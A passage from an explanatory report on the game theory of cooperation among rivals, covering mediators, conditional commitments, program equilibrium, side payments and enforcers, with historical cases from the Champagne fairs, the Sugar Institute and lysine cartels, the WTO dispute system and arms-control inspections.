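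With θ and *p* as before and *k* at 0.06, states that cannot talk arm with a probability of 40 per cent. War breaks out whenever both have armed, which is 16 per cent of the time. If direct talks let one in nine pairs of strong states settle, and states armed no more than before, the chance of war would fall to about 14 per cent. But states would then do better by arming than by staying weak, so more would arm. Arming would rise until a strong state again faced a 40 per cent chance of war. At that point 45 per cent of states would arm, and the overall chance of war would be 18 per cent.

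| | Chance that a state arms | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| No talks | 40% | 16% |
| Direct talks that settle one strong pair in nine | 45% | 18% |
| Best mediator | 36% | 11% |

A mediator avoids this side effect because it gives strong states no more than they would expect from fighting. The gains from peace go to weak states, which makes staying weak more attractive. Meirowitz and colleagues proved that no institution without outside information or its own money could do better, even if it also aimed to discourage arming.

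The finding about direct talks applies only when arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive. In the example, *k* must be between 0.05 and 0.067, a narrow range. The finding also depends on arming being secret, and Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether inspections would lead to more arming or less. In Baliga and Sjöström's earlier model, talk reduced arming because the states talked before they armed. Here the talks come after arming and soften its consequences.

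### An extremist who wants conflict

A third party can also cause a conflict with words. Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, added an extremist to their arms race model. The extremist lives in state A, knows A's cost of arming, and wants A to arm and B to hold back. It can only send a public message.

Suppose that states' costs of arming are evenly spread between 0 and 1, that a state loses 0.8 if it is unarmed against an armed rival, and that it gains 0.2 if it arms against an unarmed one. A fifth of states then always arm and a fifth never do. Without the extremist, each state arms if its cost is below 0.5, so neither arms in 25 per cent of encounters.

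The extremist issues a provocation only if A's cost is between about 0.55 and 0.68. In that range, A would otherwise hold back but will arm if it is sufficiently afraid of B. B infers from the provocation that A is about to arm, so B arms unless it is a state that never arms. A now faces an 80 per cent chance that B is armed, so it arms too.

Silence also does harm, because B infers from it that A is not one of the moderates whom the extremist would have provoked. B then puts the probability that A will arm at 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent without an extremist. Counting both provocation and silence, mutual restraint falls from 25 to 13 per cent of encounters and mutual arming rises from 25 to 42 per cent. Even the most hawkish leaders of A are worse off, since they would have armed anyway and now face a more heavily armed rival.

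As with any cheap talk, it is also an equilibrium for both states to ignore the extremist. But once they expect each other to react, neither can safely ignore a provocation alone. An appeal for calm may fail for the reason Aumann gave for doubting promises. Baliga and Sjöström add that a leader who does not respond may look weak at home. One of their examples is the December 2001 attack on India's parliament, which they attribute to militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilised, and Pakistan moved troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

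The extremist has to speak in public because it influences A only by alarming B where A can see it. A pacifist in the same position would have no influence. Whatever A's type, it would send the message that made B less likely to arm, so B would learn nothing from it. In disputes like the one over the fishing ground, where each side backs down if it expects the other to press ahead, only the pacifist has influence. A peace rally in A makes B bolder, so A backs down, which helps B and hurts A.

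## Third parties who act or enforce: delegation, contracts and the enforcer's own incentives

An outsider can help rivals cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once by acting for them, holding their money or penalising them, but not by recommendations alone. The players then depend on the outsider to use these powers honestly.

### A mediator that acts for those who sign

In *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009), Monderer and Tennenholtz studied mediators that act for players who delegate to them. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a mediator can announce that it will cooperate for both players if both sign up, but defect for a player who signs up alone. Either player may stay out and choose its own action.

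| | B signs up | B stays out and defects | B stays out and cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signs up | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| A stays out and defects | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| A stays out and cooperates | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 |

If B signs up, A earns 2 by signing up too, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. If B stays out, signing up earns A the same as defecting, because the mediator defects on A's behalf. Signing up is therefore never worse than staying out, and it is better when B signs up. Both players signing up is an equilibrium in which they cooperate even if they never meet again.

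Mutual defection outside the scheme is also an equilibrium, since a single signature changes nothing. But a player can sign without trusting the other, because it loses nothing if the other stays out. If signing carried a fee of *f*, however, a player should sign only if it thinks the probability that the other will sign is at least *f*, which is 10 per cent for a fee of 0.1.

In larger groups, several players may also leave together. Tennenholtz reports in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* that in any symmetric game with 120 players, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff and still give no group of up to five a reason to leave. When players differ, a mediator that pursues the highest total may give one of them less than it could earn alone. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) therefore adds constraints that make signing up worthwhile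 for each player.

Signatories must also give up control of their own actions. If A could sign up and then secretly defect, the mediator would still cooperate on B's behalf, and A would earn 3. An agent who holds both players' deposits can prevent this, but one who promises to restrain a state's army can do so only if they command that army.

### Commitments that depend on other commitments

Players can get the same result if each hires an agent. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, imagine a divorcing couple whose settlement is a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who always defects, or a flexible one, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, their lawyers cooperate.

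The lawyers respond to each other's type rather than action, which avoids a circularity. If one player commits to match the other's action and the other commits to do the opposite, no pair of actions satisfies both commitments. If both commit to match, mutual cooperation and mutual defection each satisfy both commitments. Kalai and colleagues therefore require each commitment to specify an action for every commitment the other player might make.

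They proved that with a rich enough set of such commitments, the players in any two-player game can achieve every outcome the folk theorem allows, without repeating the game. In one example, two players each choose to fight or give way. If both fight, they earn 2 each. If only one fights, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If neither fights, both earn nothing. A mediator who only recommends cannot improve on 2 each, because each player earns more by fighting, whatever the other does. With conditional commitments, the players can hold a fair lottery over who gives way and earn 5 each on average.

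Such a commitment is credible only if the other side can see it and the player who made it cannot withdraw it. The arrangement would fail if a player could secretly instruct a lawyer to defect. The players also have to choose compatible commitments from among many. Kalai and colleagues compare them to a buyer and seller in an office full of blank contracts, who are unlikely to sign the same one unless they talk first. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the approach to players with private information, who can agree to reveal it only under certain conditions.

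This kind of cooperation may hurt outsiders. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price makes a conditional commitment, and if all shops do this, none gains by undercutting the monopoly price.

### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) let each player submit a computer program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. If both submit a program that cooperates when the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, both cooperate and earn 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated earns at most 1.

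This arrangement is fragile, because two programs with the same purpose will defect if their texts differ by a single character. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that look for a mathematical proof about what the other will do, including one that cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two programs of this kind cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. According to the theorem, anyone who can prove that a statement is true if it is provable can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true.

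A program can also predict the other by running it. If each ran the other, neither would ever finish. One solution is a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs always finish and always cooperate. Against this program, a player whose program always defects would earn 3 in 5 per cent of cases and 1 in the rest, or 1.1 on average, which is less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* proves that programs of this general kind cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's can unless they share a source of random numbers.

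All these programs work only if the text a player shows is the text that runs and the player must then take the action the program outputs. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to carry out those actions. A government could publish a cooperative program and ignore its output.

### Paying a rival to cooperate

Rivals can also use payments to change the payoff from defecting. For example, each player could make a binding promise to pay the other 1.5 if it defects while the other cooperates.

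| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A defects | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and nobody pays when both cooperate. The payment has to exceed 1, like the fine described earlier. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives a similar example with a payment of exactly 1, which leaves each player indifferent. Somebody must still establish who defected, although *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) argues that contracts to transfer rewards can be easier to specify and enforce than contracts that dictate actions.

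Players who write their promises separately may not choose promises that sustain cooperation. In *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2005) showed that binding offers of payment do not always lead to efficient outcomes, even when contracts cost nothing and everyone knows the payoffs. For example, suppose a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma earns 3.5 instead of 3. A can cancel any payment B has promised by promising to return the money. A can then offer B 1.1 for cooperating, and defect. B does best to accept, because mutual defection would pay only 1, and A earns 2.4 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation. B can use the same tactic, so no pair of separate promises reliably keeps both cooperating.

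*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents that use such devices, summarises the result as ruling out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma through one-sided promises. This is too broad, because A's tactic is profitable only if a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than the other needs as compensation for cooperating with a defector. With the usual payoffs both amounts are 1, so the tactic would earn A slightly less than 2, and the promises of 1.5 are an equilibrium.

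A player can also use a promise of payment to rule out one of its own options. Geffner and colleagues describe two drivers heading towards each other. The combined payoff is highest, at 3, if the first swerves and the second goes straight. But the first driver can promise to pay 20 if that happens. Swerving would then leave the first driver much worse off, so the second driver expects the first to go straight, and swerves. The first driver earns 2 instead of 1, and the combined payoff falls to 2.

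Joint acceptance removes this danger. After the players have made their promises, each votes on them, and one vote against cancels them all. If one player tries to exploit the other, the other votes against the promises and both fall back on mutual defection. Geffner and colleagues think this is often unrealistic, because it lets players nullify each other's binding contracts. A court could refuse to recognise one-sided promises, but it could not stop a rival from binding itself in some other way.

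Their alternative is for players to make promises in small steps, with a cap on each step and a new round only if everyone agrees. In one example, if two players both start a joint project, A gains 10 and B loses 3. If only one starts, each loses 2, and if neither does, both get 0. In each of six rounds, A promises B another 1 if the project goes ahead, which makes the project worth 4 to A and 3 to B. If either departs from the plan, both stop and do nothing. Because each promise is capped at 1, no single unexpected promise can make doing nothing unstable, so the threat to do nothing remains credible. Geffner and colleagues proved that this method works in nearly all finite games that have an inefficient equilibrium to fall back on. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient outcomes of a certain type than two who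 make them simultaneously.

An outsider with money can sometimes help without spending any. In the stag hunt, the guarantee for lone cooperators described earlier costs nothing if it works, because both players then cooperate and neither claims it. Tennenholtz reports that an outsider can secure an outcome for free in this way only if that outcome is already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma, so the outsider would have to pay each player at least 1 every time both cooperated.

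### When outside enforcement is worth its cost

Someone has to enforce a binding promise, and enforcement costs money. In 2003, the economist Avinash Dixit examined how large a community must be before this cost is worth paying. In his model, traders live around a circle. They are more likely to meet their near neighbours and to hear when those neighbours cheat, but trade with distant partners is more valuable. Honesty is self-enforcing only between traders who live close enough together, so the whole community can be honest only if it is small.

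A simpler example shows how community size matters. Suppose traders with a δ of 0.9 meet at random to play the prisoner's dilemma. If one cheats, only the 100 traders nearest to it hear about it, and they defect against the cheat from then on. The cheat earns 3 from partners who have not heard and 1 from those who have. If it rarely meets the same distant victim twice, honesty earns more than cheating only when at least 56 per cent of its partners have heard, so everyone can be honest only in a community of up to 180. In larger communities, traders can still cooperate with their 100 neighbours and defect against everyone else. An enforcer who keeps everyone honest would cost 300 per period, split equally among the traders.

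| Number of traders | Average payoff without an enforcer | Average payoff with an enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 900 | 1.11 | 1.67 |

The enforcer is worth its cost only in communities of more than 400. As in Dixit's model, communities of intermediate size do worst, because they are too large to police themselves but don't have enough members to spread the cost of an enforcer. This range of sizes would be narrower if enforcement were cheaper or news travelled faster.

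### Why an enforcer would punish

The table assumes that the enforcer does its job. In 2020 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky studied specialised enforcers who bear a loss when they punish someone and so need a reason to do it. In their model, the reason is that the rest of the community stops cooperating if an enforcer fails to act.

They found that when enforcers can punish effectively, they alone should punish an ordinary cheat, and only once, while everyone else continues to cooperate. If peers punished too, the enforcer would have less reason to act, even though the extra punishment might seem to deter cheating more strongly. Suppose an enforcer with a discount factor δ of 0.9 receives 0.5 per period from a cooperative community. Refusing to act would lose it 4.5 in discounted future income, so it will bear a cost of up to 4.5 to punish a cheat. If peers responded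 to each offence by permanently halving their cooperation, and the enforcer's income halved too, it would bear a cost of only 2.25. When enforcers are less effective, peers should help to punish ordinary cheats. The medieval law merchant, whose judges had little power of their own, relied on traders to do this.

An enforcer may still refuse to punish a member it depends on. Suppose the enforcer earns 0.5 per period, of which 0.4 comes from one trader who would leave if punished. Punishing that trader would lose the enforcer 0.4 per period, while refusing would lose it at most 0.1, even if every other trader left. The large trader can therefore escape punishment without paying a bribe. Funding the enforcer from many small contributions, or making payment compulsory, reduces this risk.

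### Bribery and extortion

A delegated mediator can also take a bribe from one side. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would pay up to 1 for the mediator to defect for A while cooperating for B. Suppose the mediator earns 0.1 per period from each pair of clients and loses their business for good if it takes the bribe. It will stay honest only if 0.1δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.91.

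If a mediator has 100 pairs of clients and would lose them all by taking one bribe, a δ of about 0.09 is enough to keep it honest. But if it can take bribes from all 100 pairs at once, the required δ returns to 0.91. A reputation therefore protects clients much better against occasional bribes than against a mediator that plans to cheat everyone and disappear.

An enforcer who can penalise players who have done nothing wrong may extort them. Extortion also weakens deterrence, which depends on how much worse a cheat is treated than an honest player. Suppose a player gains 1 by defecting, and the enforcer fines every defector 1.5. The fine alone would deter defection. But if the enforcer also extorts 1 from everyone who cooperates, defectors lose only 0.5 more than cooperators, so players defect.

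Players can limit extortion if they are free to leave. A delegated mediator can charge each player at most 1 per period, the entire gain from cooperation, because above that the player does better without it. This limit disappears if the mediator can also penalise players who never signed up.

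## Merchants, cartels, trade courts and arms treaties: the historical record

Merchants in medieval Europe often traded with strangers who would soon be beyond the reach of any local court. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how a judge who could not seize a cheat's goods might have kept traders honest.

### A judge who cannot collect

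Suppose each trade is a prisoner's dilemma with each of the earlier payoffs reduced by 1. Two honest traders earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. If only one trader cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the victim loses 1. No trader meets the same partner twice.

Strangers could trade honestly if everyone knew how a partner had behaved in its last trade. The next trader to meet a cheat could punish it by cheating in return, which would make honesty worthwhile whenever δ is at least 0.5. If traders knew nothing about their partners' pasts, they would all cheat, because nothing a trader did now would affect how anyone treated it later.

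In the model, a judge supplies the missing information as follows.

1. Before trading, each trader may pay *Q* to ask the judge whether its partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and each either deals honestly or cheats.
3. A trader who made a query may then appeal to the judge, at a cost of *C*.
4. If one trader cheated an honest partner who appeals, the judge awards the victim *J*.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay. Paying costs it *f*(*J*), which may be more than *J* because assets such as land can lose value when they change hands.
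6. The judge keeps a permanent record of any judgment that the cheat does not pay.

Traders who have no unpaid judgments make a query before every trade. They deal honestly if both have done so and neither has a bad record, and otherwise they cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade. If a lone cheat earns α, Milgrom and colleagues proved that this is an equilibrium when

(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and *f*(*C*).

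The left side is the value of a trader's future business minus what the trader pays for queries. A cheat will pay the judgment only if it costs no more than losing this business. The judgment must also cost the cheat at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating. Finally, it must bring the victim at least the cost of appealing, or the victim will not appeal and the judge will never learn of the offence.

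Traders also need a reason to pay for queries, because checking records mostly benefits others by deterring cheats. The judge provides that reason by hearing appeals only from traders who made a query, so a trader who skips it gets cheated and has no remedy.

If a query costs 0.1, an appeal costs 0.5 and payment loses no value, the smallest judgment that works is 1, and traders need a δ of at least 0.53. If an appeal costs 2, the judgment must be at least 2 and the required δ rises to 0.69. Expensive appeals can therefore make honesty impossible, even though nobody cheats in equilibrium and so nobody pays for an appeal.

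Almendares (2025), in *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, emphasises that the law merchant system needs little information. Traders only have to know whether a partner has an unpaid judgment against them, whereas a blockchain such as Bitcoin's records every transaction. Traders who cheat can also clear their names by paying the judgment, which the blacklists described earlier do not allow.

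### When the judge demands a bribe

A judge who controls traders' reputations can threaten to ruin them. Milgrom and colleagues considered a judge who threatens to falsely report an unpaid judgment against an honest trader unless the trader pays a bribe. They assumed the judge would carry out the threat, since otherwise the trader could ignore it.

In their solution, the judge expects anyone who has ever paid a bribe to pay again. From then on it demands α − *Q* before every trade, which is everything the trader could earn by cheating. Someone who pays once therefore has no future profits to protect, and might as well cheat that day's partner and ignore the judgment. A trader who refuses loses one trade and then carries on as before. Refusing is better if

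α − *Q* ≤ (1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ).

The judge then gains nothing from the threat and loses the fee for that trade. The victim does not have to convince anyone else that the judge is corrupt.

The table shows how patient traders must be when the judge is honest and when the judge might demand bribes. The last three rows use examples from the original article, in which half of any payment is lost in transfer.

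| Lone cheat earns | Cost of a query | Lowest δ with an honest judge | Lowest δ if the judge may demand bribes | Expected trades at each δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 2.1 and 3.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 3 and 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 5 and 6 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 10 and 11 |

In every row, traders must expect exactly one more trade to resist extortion than they would need with an honest judge, because they lose one trade if they refuse to pay a bribe. All three published examples only just meet the condition for an honest judge, so they fail the stricter one.

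A trader with a bad record might also bribe the judge to hide it. In the first row, such a trader could earn 1.9 by cheating an unsuspecting partner and share the money with the judge, whose fee for the trade is at most 0.2. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest kind of corruption to prevent, and they did not solve the problem.

### The courts at the Champagne fairs

Milgrom and colleagues based their model partly on the Champagne fairs, which were held six times a year across four towns and were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. They argued that merchants there had developed private courts without the help of a state. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the evidence and found no private judges.

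The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts, and foreign merchants could bring cases at most of them. By the 1170s the counts had also appointed wardens for the fairs, whom Milgrom and colleagues had taken for private judges. By the 1260s the wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use town and church courts, and competition for their business gave all the courts a reason to be impartial.

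A debtor who had gone home was harder to reach. After about 1260 the wardens would ask the authorities where he was to make him pay. If at least three letters failed, the wardens could threaten to ban all merchants under that authority from the fairs. In 1299 they asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 *livres* to a merchant from Prato. The mayor decided the man owed nothing, so the wardens threatened to ban London's merchants, rather than Florence's, from the fairs.

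The threat thus targeted the court that had failed to act. Edwards and Ogilvie showed that princely officials imposed the bans, and that many merchants at the fairs belonged to no organised community there. The economist Avner Greif had instead described the bans as reprisals by one merchant community against another.

The bans were slow and often failed. London stalled the wardens for seven years in one case, and Florence for four in another. Edwards and Ogilvie also found no evidence that the wardens used bans to enforce merchants' contracts before 1260, although the fairs had been thriving for 80 years by then. They suggest that debtors paid because the courts would pursue them if they came back, and they would lose the best market in Europe if they stayed away.

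This explanation keeps the model's central idea that the loss of future trade can enforce a judgment beyond a court's physical reach, but it does not support the claim that merchants could manage without public courts. Merchants at the fairs also did not have to make queries, as Milgrom and colleagues acknowledged. They argued that controls on entry did the same job by keeping out anyone with an unpaid judgment. They also wrote that the fairs jailed merchants caught cheating, so even by their account the judges there had some power to compel.

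The fairs also show the danger that an enforcer will abuse its power. The counts earned large revenues from the fairs, so they had good reason to treat all merchants fairly. In 1285 Champagne came under Philip IV of France, who wanted money for his wars. In 1291 he arrested Italian merchants and made them pay for their release. In January 1297 his officials arrested the Flemish merchants at one of the fairs and sold their goods. Tax revenue from five of the fairs fell from 8,383 *livres* in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and 1,760 by about 1310.

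Public courts can weaken private enforcement as well as replace it. *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014) presents a model in which courts and communities tend to support different kinds of trade. In the model, people refuse to deal with a known cheat when no court is available, but some will do so if a court will protect them, so a bad reputation does the cheat less harm.

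### Sugar refiners who met every week

Cartels can provide unusually good evidence about cooperation, because their members sometimes keep detailed records that later come out in court. In December 1927, 14 firms with nearly all US cane sugar refining capacity formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute. It operated until 1936, when the Supreme Court ruled its practices illegal. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, studied more than 500 pages of notes that Louis Placé, the vice-president of a medium-sized refiner, wrote on its weekly meetings from January 1929 to mid-1930.

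The Institute restricted practices that could hide a discount, but it did not fix prices or set quotas. Refiners already matched each other's public price cuts, often within minutes, so only a secret discount could win customers from a rival. Members had to report all sales of damaged sugar, because a refiner could discount good sugar by invoicing it as water-damaged. They had to offer every customer the same credit terms, so that no refiner could let a favoured buyer pay late. They also had to avoid brokers who ran warehouses, because a refiner could return part of the price through a broker who stored the buyer's sugar.

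These rules made cheating easier to detect, but they were wasteful. Some large buyers in Buffalo found barge delivery more convenient and wanted it even at the higher rail rate. The Institute refused because barge deliveries could conceal discounts.

The margin between the price of refined sugar and its production cost rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds when the Institute began. As a share of the price, the margin more than doubled, to about three-quarters of what Genesove and Mullin considered a realistic monopoly level. They used list prices, which leave out the secret discounts that had been widespread before 1927, so the true increase was probably larger.

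At the meetings, refiners gave notice of changes that others might mistake for cheating. They also argued over accusations. In March 1929 one firm accused another of secretly cutting its price by loading barges without charge. The accused firm defended itself by citing the literal meaning of "free on board", although several people testified that the vessel had always borne the cost of loading. In another case, an investigator produced an invoice that seemed to show a refiner selling to a forbidden broker in Detroit. Placé examined it and concluded that it proved nothing, although he still suspected the refiner. The members of Green and Porter's cartel could not have made such distinctions, because they saw only the market price.

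Some refiners cheated. The others usually ignored isolated offences, but they answered persistent ones in kind. If one refiner charged the cheaper barge rate for rail deliveries, the others did the same but left their sugar prices and credit terms alone. They threatened to abandon the rules only in the South, where cheating was widespread.

In the simplest models of repeated play, players threaten severe punishment and nobody cheats. The refiners instead tolerated some cheating to avoid punishing firms for honest mistakes. Genesove and Mullin think this was partly because refiners sold their sugar through brokers, who earned a commission on every sale and so had a strong incentive to offer secret discounts themselves. A refiner could not easily tell them to follow the rules one week and ignore them the next.

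The weekly meetings also gave refiners a chance to talk each other out of punishments, which might undermine a cartel, according to Farrell and Maskin's theory. Genesove and Mullin found no sign that this happened. But the punishments were mostly mild, so there was little to gain by renegotiating them. Firms that met every week may have avoided harsher threats because nobody would have believed such threats.

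Levenstein and Suslow, in *Cartel bargaining and monitoring*, list agreeing on terms, enforcing them and preventing entry among a cartel's main tasks. The Institute did badly at preventing entry. Imports of refined sugar, nearly all from Cuba, rose from less than half a per cent of American consumption to 6 per cent in the Institute's first year and almost 15 per cent by 1933. Coca-Cola, the largest buyer, switched entirely to foreign suppliers.

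### Quotas, sales reports and a hired supervisor

Later cartels compared their sales directly. In the early 1990s the main producers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, had to choose how to divide the market. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2011) report in *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* that two of them, Ajinomoto and Sewon, wanted to give each firm its own territory. The American firm Archer Daniels Midland persuaded them to adopt sales quotas instead.

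The lysine and vitamin producers regularly reported their sales to each other. They expected a firm that had exceeded its quota to buy from one that had fallen short. Suppose the agreed price is 10 a tonne and a firm sells ten extra tonnes by secretly charging 9. It earns 90 from those sales but then has to buy ten tonnes from a rival for 100, so cheating leaves it worse off.

Harrington and Skrzypacz modelled cartels whose members cannot see each other's prices or sales. They found conditions under which firms report their sales truthfully and then compensate each other based on those reports. Compensation avoids the losses of a price war. The result fits the lysine, vitamin and citric acid cartels well.

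Firms with separate territories may need to share less information. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* gives conditions under which they earn more by keeping their sales and prices private, if each acts as a local monopolist and stays out of the others' markets. The system Ajinomoto and Sewon proposed might therefore have required fewer reports than the one the cartel adopted.

Some European cartels hired an outsider to manage their information. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, worked for producers of heat stabilisers, a type of plastic additive. It gave them a place to meet, shared market data and negotiated compromises, according to European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015). Its services also included checking reported figures at members' premises, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU's highest court confirms liability of cartel facilitators* (2015).

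AC-Treuhand could therefore do more than a mediator who knows only what the parties say. But it could not penalise cheats, so the members had to do that themselves. The members also had a legal reason to use an outsider. Under European rules, a cartel member that confesses can escape punishment, but one that supervised the others risks losing this immunity as a ringleader.

One of the producers eventually confessed. The European Commission fined the producers and AC-Treuhand in 2009, and the European Court of Justice upheld the consultancy's liability in *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), even though it had never sold heat stabilisers. Noerr's *European Court of Justice landmark ruling establishing liability of cartel facilitator* (2015) reports that AC-Treuhand received two fines of €174,000 each. AC-Treuhand or its predecessor had worked for many cartels, so the risk of being caught had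 not deterred it.

In all these cases, rivals overcame the temptation to defect, and their customers were worse off for it. Sugar buyers paid for the refiners' higher margins, and farmers paid more for lysine. Governments offer immunity to cartel members who confess because it increases the temptation to defect. Competition laws may also restrict agreements that would benefit the public, including agreements between AI laboratories to limit what they build.

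### Trade rulings that the winner has to enforce

Governments that belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) face a problem like the one in the law merchant model. A WTO panel can rule that a tariff breaks the rules, but it cannot make a government remove it. The government that brought the complaint has to enforce the ruling.

The procedure starts with consultations, usually lasting up to 60 days. If they fail, a panel of experts hears the case, and until 2019 either side could appeal on points of law to a standing Appellate Body. The members adopt the final ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The loser then has a reasonable period to comply. If it does not, and the two sides cannot agree on compensation, the winner may ask permission to raise its own tariffs against the loser. Arbitrators make sure this retaliation is no greater than the harm.

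The ruling makes retaliation easier to justify. A government that raised tariffs without one might look like the one breaking the rules, just as a sugar refiner could be accused of cheating if it retaliated before the Institute had heard the case. The limit on retaliation also prevents one dispute from becoming a general trade war.

Retaliation that matches the harm does not necessarily deter a violation, particularly when it is slow. The United States imposed steel tariffs in March 2002 and lost the resulting case. The European Union then threatened duties on about $2.2 billion of American goods, which led President George W. Bush to withdraw the tariffs in December 2003. By then they had been in force for 21 months, and the United States paid no penalty for them.

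Small countries also find it hard to retaliate, because tariffs raise prices for their own consumers and barely affect a large economy. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on internet gambling. In 2007 arbitrators allowed it to suspend protection for American copyrights and patents, up to $21 million a year, rather than raise tariffs, but the United States kept its restrictions.

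The system also depended on all the members agreeing to appoint its judges. The United States argued that the Appellate Body was exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments. In December 2019 the terms of two of the three remaining judges ended, leaving too few to hear an appeal, and the last judge left a year later.

A government that loses before a panel can now keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the appeals body has no members to hear the case. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did the same in 2023 after panels ruled against a later set of its steel and aluminium tariffs. Governments filed about 20 new complaints in 2019 and fewer than ten a year from 2020 to 2023.

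In 2020 the European Union, China and several other WTO members set up a substitute system for settling appeals between themselves by arbitration. By 2025 it covered more than 50 members, counting each EU country separately. Its arbitrators decided their first appeal in December 2022, in a dispute over Colombian duties on frozen chips. The United States has not joined. When it raised tariffs on most of its trading partners in 2025, many negotiated with it directly instead of waiting for a ruling.

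This history supports both sides of the argument between Hobbes and Keohane. Many governments kept accepting rulings even though no common power could enforce them, and when the old system for obtaining rulings failed, they built a new one. But they could not bind the largest member once it no longer wanted to take part.

### Inspections that help an attacker

Governments that sign an arms treaty need to know whether the others are keeping to it. In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also show a rival where and how to attack. A state may therefore refuse inspectors even if it intends to comply.

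The prisoner's dilemma used earlier illustrates the trade-off. Suppose two states with a δ of 0.9 agree not to build a weapon. Inspectors see a fraction *t* of each state's military sites every year and detect a violation with probability *t*. Detection ends the treaty for good. If inspections are harmless, the treaty holds when inspectors see at least one site in nine.

Now suppose each state also loses *st* a year, because the rival learns about its weaknesses. The treaty then holds only if

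*t*(1 − *st*) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

If *s* is 2, inspectors must see between a sixth and a third of the sites. If they see less than that, a state does better by cheating, and if they see more, the treaty becomes too dangerous to be worth keeping. If *s* is above 2.25, no level of inspection works, even though both states would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, in great-power competition before the Second World War, and in the Cold War. They estimated that these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq's fears had some basis. In 1999 American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam Hussein.

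Their argument offers another explanation for the failed talks of the 1950s, which Fearon thought the United States had prolonged to get better terms. In July 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. The Soviet Union had fewer bombers than many Americans believed, so it had a weakness to hide. Satellites could later photograph missile sites without permission, so a treaty that relied on them revealed little that the other side could not already see.

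### Inspected missiles and uninspected laboratories

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors visited bases, watched missiles being destroyed and were stationed permanently outside a factory in each country. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections posed relatively little military risk because most of what the inspectors saw was about to be scrapped.

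The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

Governments later spent years negotiating inspections for the convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the inspections would not reliably catch cheats but would put military and commercial secrets at risk. These two objections match the two sides of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off.

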